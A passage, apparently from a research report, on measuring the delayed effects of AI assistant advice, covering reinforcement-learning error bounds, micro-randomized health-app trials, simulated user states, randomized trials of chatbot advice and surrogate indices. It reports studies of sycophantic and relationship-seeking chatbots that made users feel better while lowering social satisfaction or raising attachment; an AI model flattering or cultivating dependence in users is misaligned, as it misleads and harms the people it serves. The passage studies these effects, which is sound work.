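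To discover this, a learner has to estimate the long-run value of each action. The gap between the best action and the next best is called the *advantage*, and here it is small, because one Choc barely moves satisfaction and the system can go back to Kale at the next step. If errors in the estimates are large compared with the advantage, the learner can pick the wrong action, and it will repeat the mistake whenever a similar state comes up. Mladenov and colleagues bound the error by

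ε × r_max / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward available in one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the learner's summary of the past distorts its forecast of the next state. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 100. Developers need a long horizon to count slow effects at all, yet a long horizon also magnifies the damage from a poor estimate of the user's state. More data of the same kind will not remove this error, because it comes from what the summary leaves out.

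The bound describes the worst case, but simulations showed the same problem. With noise added to satisfaction, ten training runs produced values for Choc and Kale that were practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels.

Mladenov and colleagues make the system repeat each action several times before choosing again, so that small effects add up to something it can detect. In simulations with noisy estimates of satisfaction, repeating actions improved results by up to a factor of almost two. However, repetition also makes the system slower to react. If the system repeats every action k times, and an action's long-run value can change by at most L in one step, the loss is at most 2kL/(1 − γ). Repetition therefore does the least harm when the hidden state changes slowly. A milder version applies an artificial penalty when the system switches actions. It brought smaller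 gains, and too large a penalty did worse than none.

An assistant could give each user one style of advice, such as blunt or cautious, for a month, and developers could then compare users who received different styles. The assistant would still need to make exceptions, since someone who reports fainting needs a different reply immediately.

### Prompts that wear out

Medical researchers call a plan that adapts to a changing patient a *dynamic treatment regime*. It is a sequence of decision rules, each of which uses the patient's history so far to choose the next treatment. For the dizzy person, the first rule might be to advise a call to the pharmacist. The second might be to suggest asking about a different drug if they called and are still dizzy two weeks later, or to find out why if they never called. Researchers compare whole regimes because the best first step can depend on what comes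 after it.

Health apps apply the same idea several times a day. HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, could send a suggestion at five moments each day. In its first trial, which had 37 participants and lasted 42 days, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion at each moment. Averaged over the whole trial, suggestions increased the number of steps people took in the next half hour. But *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the effect of walking suggestions was no longer detectable by day 29.

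*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) gives two possible causes of such a decline. One is *habituation*, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they receive it. The other is *burden*, in which the prompts become a nuisance. More varied messages might reduce habituation, but they would do little for someone who wants fewer messages.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, built this wear into the second version of the app, designed for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was mildly raised. The app keeps a "dosage" score X:

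Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95Xₜ + 1 if it has sent a suggestion since the last decision, or 0.95Xₜ if it hasn't

At five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in a little under three days. The app then compares the expected benefit of a suggestion over the next half hour with its delayed cost,

η(X) = γ[H(X, 0) − H(X, 1)]

where H(X, 1) is the total later reward that the app expects if it sends a suggestion now, and H(X, 0) is the total if it stays silent. Sending is worthwhile only if the immediate benefit is larger than η(X). The app is unsure of the benefit, so it sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the benefit is large enough. Liao and colleagues kept that probability between 0.1 and 0.8, so that the app would go on learning and researchers could analyze the data afterward.

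This design avoids much of the difficulty that Mladenov and colleagues describe. The app can't observe annoyance directly, but it can count exactly how many suggestions it has sent, so the dosage score serves as a substitute. This design required Liao and colleagues to assume that a suggestion affects later rewards only through the dosage score. An assistant could similarly count its recent alarming warnings as a rough substitute for trust. The count alone would not be enough for the tablets example, because advice about medicine also changes the person's health and supply.

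A nudge's effect can fade even when the nudge has succeeded. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested videos that put each participant's face on the body of someone who exercised better. In the four-week study of 31 people, those who watched the videos kept outperforming the control group, but they improved more slowly after two weeks. In interviews, they described getting used to the videos and also adopting the goal the videos showed. A daily reminder to take a tablet may stop changing anything because it has become irritating, or because the person now takes the tablet out of habit. Someone who looks only at responses to the reminder can't tell which, but a model with separate variables for trust and habit can at least represent the difference.

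### User states in recent dialogue systems

Three systems from 2026 explicitly represent the user's state in a conversation with a language model: PUMA (Luo and colleagues), Cog-Sim (Ma, Chen and colleagues, *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*), and the system in *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues).

| System | What the state contains | Who or what fills it in | What the system predicts |
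|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | One of three stages of readiness to change | A language model, scored against labels on transcripts | The client's stage now and at the next turn |
| Cog-Sim | Beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions | A language model, within fixed rules | How a simulated user reacts to a remark |
| Mind2Dialogue | Slow-changing values and constraints, and passing moods and concerns | A language model | The reply of an assistant that knew the user's state |

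**PUMA** works on motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change a behavior. A client may see no problem, may recognize one but hesitate, or may be ready to plan a change. PUMA estimates the stage and forecasts how each possible counseling move would alter it. According to the theory behind it, the system should choose the move a with the lowest value of

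G(a) = E[H(next state | response)] + E[−log p(response)]

where E means the expected value. H is the uncertainty about the client's next state that would remain after hearing their response, and p is high for responses that the designers want to hear. A good move therefore reveals something about the client or brings them closer to changing. In practice, fixed prompts to a language model do most of this work, so the formula is more a guide to the design than an exact calculation.

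On 427 turns from annotated sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time and the next turn's stage 71.7% of the time. A long prompt containing the conversation but no explicit state reached 66.7% on the current stage, only 2.2 points lower. The forecast is also less impressive than it looks, because clients tend to stay at one stage for several turns. A rule that always predicted "no change" might also do well, but Luo and colleagues don't report results for one. In a second dataset, AnnoMI, the labels record whether each remark favors change, opposes it or does neither, and the label can easily differ from one turn to the next. There, PUMA got 63.9% of the current labels right, but only 53.2% of the next ones.

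Even a perfect score would only mean agreement with labels that a person or a model assigned by reading a transcript. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, had GPT-4 label the client's stage throughout the sessions of 86 clients from AnnoMI. Two people reviewed GPT-4's labels and agreed on their own, which matched GPT-4's 87.31% of the time. Seeing GPT-4's answers first may have raised the agreement. The reviewers also had only the text, so a client who claimed to be ready but wasn't could have misled both them and GPT-4.

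A simulated client's stage is much easier to infer. In *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inferred it correctly 93.32% of the time, perhaps because the simulator wrote each client's words to fit a given stage. Real people don't always talk in a way that matches their readiness.

**Cog-Sim** invents a user, rather than inferring a real person's state, and keeps that user's state consistent from turn to turn. A classifier labels each of the assistant's remarks as an attempt to influence the user, a request for information, or social talk. Any remark can change the user's emotions, but only attempts at influence can change the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model proposes those changes, and fixed rules limit them.

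Ma and colleagues tested whether stronger arguments or offers produced stronger reactions in simulated users. Starting from identical states, they gave the users four levels of input, from weak evidence or no offer to a concrete proposal or a full-price offer. A language model rated how far each user moved, from 0 to 3. The average rose from 0.60 to 1.55 in emotional support, from 1.12 to 1.87 in requests for donations, and from 0.23 to 2.01 in price negotiation. These results show that the simulator reacts in the right direction, but not that real people would move by similar amounts, because the test had no human responses to compare with.

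The rule that questions never change beliefs is also doubtful. Motivational interviewing depends on questions that get people to think again, and "Has anyone checked your blood pressure since the dizziness began?" could change a user's mind about stopping the tablets. But Cog-Sim can do something impossible with real people: it can save a user's state, try one reply, then go back and try another. This gives the counterfactual comparison directly, although the answer is only as good as the simulator. (Simulators can also pick up biases from the logs used to train them.)

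**Mind2Dialogue** creates training examples from an invented user state. At each turn, a language model updates the state, writes the user's message from it, and then writes a reply as an "Oracle" assistant that can see the state. Wang and colleagues train an ordinary assistant on these replies without showing it the state, so it has to learn which clues in the conversation matter.

They tested the trained assistants on existing benchmarks, so the results measure skills that should help with reading users. On a test of writing replies that respect preferences the user revealed earlier, scores rose by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points across three base models. On questions about what a story character believes, given what the character does or doesn't know, scores rose by 13.0 points for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama but fell by 8.2 for OLMo, so an assistant can get better at following preferences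 while getting worse at inferring beliefs.

Wang and colleagues describe their state fields as "simulator-defined control variables, not measurements of a real user's mental state". Ma and colleagues give a similar warning about Cog-Sim. A developer who used either system for the tablets example would get a plausible number for the person's trust that nobody had checked against what such people do.

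All three systems also concentrate on the conversation. Of the four steps, they model how a reply changes the user's mind and what the user then writes back. Cog-Sim's simulated users can promise a donation or agree on a price, but the dialogue ends there, without showing whether they pay. None of the systems models whether a person takes the tablet the next morning, or how skipping it affects their blood pressure.

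## Measuring what people do after they get advice

Researchers have to follow real people after the conversation ends to find out whether they take the next morning's tablet. A randomized trial assigns advice by chance, so the groups being compared differ only by luck in age, health and how ready people already were to stop. If their outcomes differ by more than luck would explain, the advice caused the difference.

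### Designing the trial

A developer comparing two versions of an assistant could randomly assign a version to each reply or to each user. Randomizing by reply produces more data, but a user who gets advice from one version on Monday still has the beliefs they formed then when the other version replies on Thursday. If the outcome is the user's blood pressure on day 90, the developer can't tell which version affected it. Assigning each user to one version throughout is therefore better for measuring late outcomes.

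Researchers can't give reply A to people with high blood pressure if they expect it to harm them. They could instead compare reply B with the reply the current assistant would give, and have a safety check replace dangerous replies in both groups. This makes the trial safer for participants, but it no longer measures what the dangerous replies would have done.

The comparison group also determines what a difference means.

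| Comparison group | What the difference measures | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant in another style | The effect of the style | Whether either version beats no assistant |
| A chat about something else | The effect of discussing the problem, beyond that of chatting | Whether chatting itself helps |
| No assistant, or access only after the trial | The effect of having the assistant | How much comes from attention and hope and how much from the advice |

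The specification for the tablets example sets the main follow-up at 90 days. Messaging people after a week as well would show who had called a pharmacist while they still remember. But asking people whether they are taking their tablets reminds them to take them, so both groups need the same questions on the same days. A random part of each group could get only the final question, to show how much the earlier questions affected the results.

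Some people will never send the final reading. This causes little bias if the same sorts of people drop out of both groups, but advice can affect who answers. Someone who stopped the tablets against advice may be embarrassed to say so. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of a mental-health app in Mexico in which women with the app were 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to miss a weekly question about their mood. The researchers therefore calculated *Lee bounds*, which involves removing people from the group that answered more often until the response rates match. This is done once by removing those with the best outcomes and once by removing those with the worst.

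Suppose 1,000 users get reply A and another 1,000 get reply B, and 800 of the first group and 900 of the second send a blood pressure reading. Blood pressure is controlled in 480 of the 800 (60%) and 684 of the 900 (76%). To match the response rates, we remove 100 of the people who sent readings after reply B. If all 100 had controlled blood pressure, 584 of the remaining 800 have it controlled, or 73%. If none did, 684 of the 800 do, or 85.5%. The effect of reply B is then between 13 and 25.5 percentage points, before allowing for chance. These bounds apply to people who would send a reading after either reply, and they assume that reply B never stops anyone from sending one.

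An assistant that sends many small prompts allows a different design. The first HeartSteps study was a micro-randomized trial, meaning that chance decided separately about each prompt. Its 37 participants therefore provided up to 7,770 chances to compare a prompt with silence. The effect at each moment is

E[next outcome | prompt] − E[next outcome | no prompt]

averaged over the people who could receive a prompt then, whatever prompts they had received before. Researchers can see whether the effect fades, or whether it is larger on days when the person feels dizzy. But the design can't show whether 90 days of prompts lower blood pressure, because every participant gets a mixture of prompts and silence. To answer both questions, researchers can first assign some people to receive no prompts at all, and then randomize the individual prompts for everyone else.

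### Measuring whether people acted

The cheapest way to learn whether people took their tablets is to ask them, but they may misremember or give the answer they think researchers want. Pharmacy records avoid both problems and also cover people who stop answering surveys. Researchers use these records to calculate the *proportion of days covered*, the share of days on which the patient had medicine available.

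However, a refill record can't show whether anyone swallowed the tablets, and it can be slow to show that someone has stopped. If the dizzy person has just collected a 90-day supply and stops tonight, their record will show no gap until day 90. Pill counts show the change sooner, though a patient can hide this by throwing tablets away. Some devices record each opening of the bottle, and one app for stroke patients used the phone's camera to confirm that they took each dose. None of these measures replaces the cuff reading in the tablets example.

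Whether a chatbot appears to work may depend on how its effect is measured. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomized trials of patients with long-term illnesses. Trials that asked patients about their medicine-taking showed an average benefit of 1.14 standard deviations, which is very large. Trials that counted pills showed 1.05, and trials that used refill records showed 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.37. The trials tested different chatbots on different patients, so the measure may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator with only self-reports would have good reason to distrust them.

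### Why followers are a poor comparison

Even when researchers assign advice at random, comparing participants who followed it with those who didn't can give a misleading estimate of its effect, because participants chose whether to follow it. Those who did may have been healthier, better organized or more hopeful from the start.

The protocol *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* planned to test refill reminders with about 10,000 patients who had conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care, plain text reminders, more carefully designed messages, or those messages plus a chatbot. After a year, none of the three text-message groups had done better on refills than the usual-care group.

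In *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence*, Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues (2025) found that, among patients who were sent text messages, those who replied at least once had medicine for 71% of days, compared with 55.9% for those who never replied. The gap was still 15.2 points after adjusting for age, illnesses and other recorded differences. But 456 of the patients who replied had written "STOP" to leave the study, and they had medicine for 67.5% of days. The messages are unlikely to have helped these patients that much. More likely, people who deal with an unwanted text also tend to deal with their prescriptions. Despite the title, Shore-Plavec and colleagues say they cannot determine causality.

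The randomized groups provide a check on the 15.2-point figure. About 46.9% of patients replied, so if the messages had raised those patients' coverage by 15.2 points, the groups that received messages would have had coverage at least 0.469 × 15.2 = 7.1 points higher than usual care. Coverage averaged 63.0% across everyone in those groups. Chen and colleagues report 60.6% for usual care, so the actual gap was only 2.4 points.

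Trials avoid this problem with an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone by their randomly assigned group, whether or not they followed the advice. Dividing the result by the share of people who engaged estimates the effect on those people alone, here 2.4 / 0.469, or about 5 points. This estimate is valid only if the messages had no effect on people who never replied, which is doubtful because someone can read a reminder and go to the pharmacy without replying.

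### One conversation, two or three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, directly tested whether people act on everyday AI advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025 for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about their situation, and talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

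The study randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. Participants in the ninth condition, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 participants completed a second session and reported what they had done.

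Across the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where GPT-4o also made suggestions. Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two settings made no clear difference.

People followed higher-stakes advice about as often as lower-stakes advice. AI graders scored how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was, and people followed more than 60% of even the higher-stakes suggestions. Of those who described the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. However, most participants brought fairly ordinary problems and the trial didn't randomize the stakes, so it provides little evidence about advice on matters like stopping a heart medicine.

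The 75.6% figure also doesn't measure the effect of the advice. In the tablets example, 90% of users keep taking their tablets after reply B, and all of them could truthfully say they had followed it. But 50% also continue after reply A, so choosing B over A changes the behavior of only 40% of users. The hobby group doesn't solve this, because its members followed different suggestions. Researchers would need to ask both groups about the same action, such as whether they had seen a doctor.

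Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to −0.03. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The hobby conversations had briefly raised well-being, but by follow-up both groups were roughly back where they had started. Advice given with personal details led to higher well-being at follow-up than advice given without them, but not higher than talking about a hobby.

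People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than those who ignored it, but among people who had talked about a hobby, the difference was 0.17. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow suggestions and feel better afterward, or those who tell researchers that they followed the advice may also like to report that it worked.

Advice can therefore strongly influence what people say they do without making them noticeably better off. Perhaps the advice was sensible but unimportant, two or three weeks was too short for a career decision to improve someone's life, or a broad score missed a narrow benefit, such as a treated toothache. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little.

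### Weeks of conversation

Twenty conversations with an AI may change someone even if one has little effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make the AI more or less "relationship-seeking" in five steps. At one end it was warm and talked about its own feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional subjects or politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

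In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones did. After a month, though, emotional health was no different (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and neither was social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

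Participants still became more attached. Those with warmer versions reported feeling sadder when conversations ended and being keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions but, on average, no higher for warm versions than for cold ones. The effect on attachment was therefore more complicated than the self-reports alone suggested.

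*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested agreeableness instead of warmth. The three-week trial assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it every other day. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, those with the sycophantic one felt better after conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they didn't feel better understood by other people or become more willing to question their own views.

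They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so another trial is needed to confirm it. The trial also recorded whether people intended to follow the advice, which may not match what they did.

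*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined whether advice becomes more influential when an assistant has information about the user. It analyzed 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version of the AI used summaries of earlier conversations, another used answers from a long survey, and a third had no information about the person. Personalization had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including how close people felt to the AI and whether they regretted sharing information with it. In every group, people became more willing to take the advice as the days passed. The study had no group without an AI, so this increase could be due to repeated conversations, the changing topics, or answering the same questions every day.

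On the first day, people whose AI could remember earlier conversations were less willing to take its advice than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. The AI had no earlier conversations to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions telling the model how to personalize its replies may have caused the difference. When designing a trial, it is therefore useful to remember that a difference between groups may not come from the feature they are named after.

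In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a four-week trial with OpenAI, apparently the one behind the 28-day preference results described earlier. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The nine conditions combined three kinds of conversation with either text or one of two voice styles. Across all conditions, participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Again, there was no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

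People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and become lonelier. People in the voice groups appeared less lonely than those in the text groups after adjusting for time spent, but having voice also led them to talk for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can reintroduce differences between people that randomization had removed.

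### An app that helped

The trial by Angelucci and colleagues had a much more positive result. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a randomly chosen half access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot, a mood diary and guided exercises. The app teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The other half got access after six months.

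Over the six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Of the women with access, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the others. Women with access also slept about ten minutes longer and missed less work. These are intention-to-treat results, so they include the 13% who never downloaded the app.

The benefits lasted after most women had stopped using the app. In the first week, 82% opened it, but by week 26 only 10% did. A second random draw gave some women six months of access instead of three. They used the app 39% more but gained nothing extra. Because the longer access was assigned at random, this is better evidence about the effect of the amount of use than the correlation in the OpenAI trial. A company judging the app by continued use would have concluded that it had failed while women were still benefiting.

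Most of these outcomes are self-reports, and women with the app knew they had it. To test whether the women were giving the answers researchers hoped for, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset what results the team expected. This did not make the effects larger.

The result is compatible with the UK trial's null result. The Mexican women were in distress, so they had more room to improve, Mindsurf taught them specific skills they could practice, and the control group had no app rather than a pleasant chat. A general assistant giving advice about tablets is more like the UK trial's GPT-4o than like Mindsurf.

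### Medicines and visits to the doctor

The Mexican trial also measured whether people sought professional help. Women with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist or psychiatrist in the previous month, so in this case the chatbot increased the use of human care instead of replacing it.

A model with good medical knowledge doesn't necessarily help users make better decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to use either one of three language models or whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

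Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than these users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The choices were also hypothetical. Someone who fears they have a brain hemorrhage may take more care than someone doing a paid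 task, and nobody checked whether participants' real use of health care changed.

The evidence on medicine-taking is thin. Chen and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.69 standard deviations across all six trials in their review, but the interval ran from 0.17 to 1.22, and results varied between trials far more than chance would explain. Most of the chatbots seem to have followed fixed scripts. In the refill trial, by far the largest, the chatbot group's adjusted advantage over usual care was 2.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

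One trial in the review resembles the tablets example. In Pakistan, 439 adults with high blood pressure got either standard care or a WhatsApp service that sent daily reminders and answered questions. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by about 7 mmHg more with the service, which is enough to matter medically. But patients could also reach a doctor at any hour, so we can't tell how much the AI contributed. By pill count, 83 of 220 patients with the service took their medicine properly, compared with 2 of 219 without it. Because so few patients in the control group did so, it is hard to know how the result would carry over to other places.

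Research on language-model chatbots for patients is at an earlier stage. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, mainly to explore whether such a chatbot was practical and showed early promise. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients who used language models while seeing doctors about real illnesses. This kind of study can show how patients use advice in making a decision, but not what they would have done without it. None of the trials described here gave people an ordinary AI assistant and then measured the effect of its advice with refill records or blood pressure readings.

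### What a null result can rule out

When a trial finds no difference, its interval shows which differences are still plausible. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues makes it unlikely that relationship-seeking AI changed average emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations in that period. But if one user in 100 got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is within the interval.

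Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an average can hide harm to a subgroup, and that searching through subgroups can produce false positives. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their feelings changed, and estimated that for every 23 people given relationship-seeking AI, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern in the ratings may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis.

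The UK trial also looked for harm to individuals. In each condition, about 6 to 8% of people crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or got clearly worse, with no sign of a difference between conditions. But only about 240 people from the hobby group completed the follow-up, few enough that chance alone could produce a gap of three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. The researchers had also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants.

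The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For controlled blood pressure in the tablets example, the chances are 0.60 and 0.76, and the formula gives about 130 people per group.

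Suppose reply B keeps more people on tablets that make them dizzy. As a result, it doubles the chance of a hospital visit for fainting within 90 days, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 (again, invented numbers). The formula gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. If a fifth of them drop out, the trial must enroll nearly 59,000. If half of each group never reads the reply, the difference between the groups halves, and the trial needs more than three times as many people. A trial just large enough to show that reply B controls blood pressure better would therefore have almost no chance of detecting this harm.

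A study that finds no cases of harm doesn't rule harm out. If none of 2,000 people comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, the upper 95% limit given by the rule of three. At that rate, 1,500 of a million users with the same question would be harmed.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by recruiting people at higher risk. If people with previous falls have a 1 in 100 chance of such a hospital visit, about 2,300 per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that risk, although the result might not apply to everyone else. A company with millions of users could instead use health records to compare large random groups, if users agreed. It could also measure an earlier, more common event, such as feeling faint on standing up, but it would first have to show that this predicts the hospital visits.

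## Predicting late outcomes from early signs

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that people use to predict a late outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumor size as a surrogate for survival. Similarly, feeling faint on standing up could be a surrogate for a later hospital visit. Surrogates save time. Without them, a developer that replaces its assistant every few months would learn how one version affected users' blood pressure only after the next version was in use.

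A treatment can improve the early sign without helping the patient. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. It won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

### How a surrogate index works

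Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The old records contain the early signs and the late outcome, but don't have to show who got which treatment. The new experiment contains the treatment and the early signs, but nobody has waited for the late outcome. The method has three steps:

1. Use the old records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early signs and from facts known beforehand, such as age.
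2. Apply the model to everyone in the new experiment, which gives each person a predicted late outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two randomized groups.

The prediction is the surrogate index,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated in the old records

where Y is the late outcome, S is the early signs and X is the facts known beforehand.

In the tablets example, the early sign could be a refill by day 30. Suppose everyone starts with a 30-day supply and refills it on time if and only if they continue taking the tablets. In the old records, 80% of people who refilled had controlled blood pressure at day 90, compared with 40% of those who didn't. In the new experiment, 50% of users refill after reply A and 90% after reply B. The average index is then 0.60 after reply A and 0.76 after reply B.

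These match the true values in the illustrative example, and the developer has them 60 days sooner. The experiment can also be smaller. By the usual formula for group sizes, about 17 people per group are enough to tell refill rates of 50% and 90% apart, while an experiment using blood pressure readings would need about 130 per group.

### When the index goes wrong

Besides random assignment, the index needs two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that advice affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Among people with the same background and refill status, the chance of controlled blood pressure must be the same after either reply. *Comparability* means that people with the same background and early signs have the same chance of controlled blood pressure in the old records and the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats both as forms of invariance, because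 the link between early and late outcomes has to stay the same across treatments (surrogacy) and across datasets (comparability). Neither assumption can be tested with the two datasets, because they contain nobody whose reply and late outcome are both known.

Surrogacy fails if reply B helps people in a way that a refill doesn't reflect. Suppose some users who call the pharmacist also get their dose adjusted, so that 85% of those who continue after reply B have controlled blood pressure. The true chance of controlled blood pressure after reply B is now 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.805. The index is still 0.76, because the pharmacy record shows a refill whether or not the dose was adjusted.

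Athey and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If comparability holds, the error is the average over everyone in the experiment of

[μ(s, B) − μ(s, A)] × ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s)) / ρ(1 − ρ)

where μ(s, B) and μ(s, A) are the chances of control after each reply for people with early sign s. The share of all users who got reply B is ρ, and ρ(s) is that share among people with early sign s. The error is small if the reply does little beyond what the early signs record. With equal groups, the formula accounts for 0.032 of the 0.045 error in the dose example. The other 0.013 comes from a failure of comparability, since the old records contain no one whose dose changed after a chat.

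Comparability can also fail by itself. For example, the old records might come from a clinic where nurses phone patients every month, while only 70% of chatbot users who refill have controlled blood pressure. The true values would then be 0.55 and 0.67, so reply B's advantage would be 0.12 instead of 0.16.

People who refill also differ in other ways from people who don't. In the text-message trial described earlier, even patients who wrote "STOP" had better refill records than those who never replied. Suppose that diet and exercise account for 15 of the 40 percentage points separating refillers' rate of control from everyone else's in the old records. Getting someone to refill then raises their chance of control by only 25 points, and reply B's advantage is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Surrogacy fails here even though the advice works only through refills, because the extra people who refill after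 reply B have less healthy habits than those who would have refilled anyway.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes a method that partly corrects for hidden traits like these. The method requires two kinds of indirect evidence about the trait. In a job-training study, the first kind could be test scores from before the training, which reflect ability but don't respond to the training. The second could be a later survey of confidence in job hunting, which also reflects hidden traits but arguably has no effect on long-term earnings once the person's early work history is known. When applied to Job Corps, a US training program, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. For the tablets, attendance at dental checkups before the chat might serve as the first kind of evidence. But the method can't correct for the adjusted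 doses, because it still assumes that treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signs.

### Satisfaction as a surrogate

Satisfaction can be measured even sooner than a refill, and in old records it may well predict blood pressure, since bad replies tend to get low ratings. Suppose the fitted line is 0.50 + 0.20 × satisfaction. Reply A, with a satisfaction of 0.90, gets an index of 0.68, and reply B, with 0.70, gets 0.64. This puts A above B, which is the wrong order. Any upward-sloping line would do the same, no matter how many old records were used to fit it.

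Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A model trained on those advertisements would then predict a high value for a clickbait advertisement that gets many clicks but interests no one in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website. Adding refills to satisfaction would help similarly. If advice works only by keeping people on their tablets, satisfaction gets a weight of about zero once the model includes refills.

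| Surrogate and situation | Estimated advantage of reply B | True advantage |
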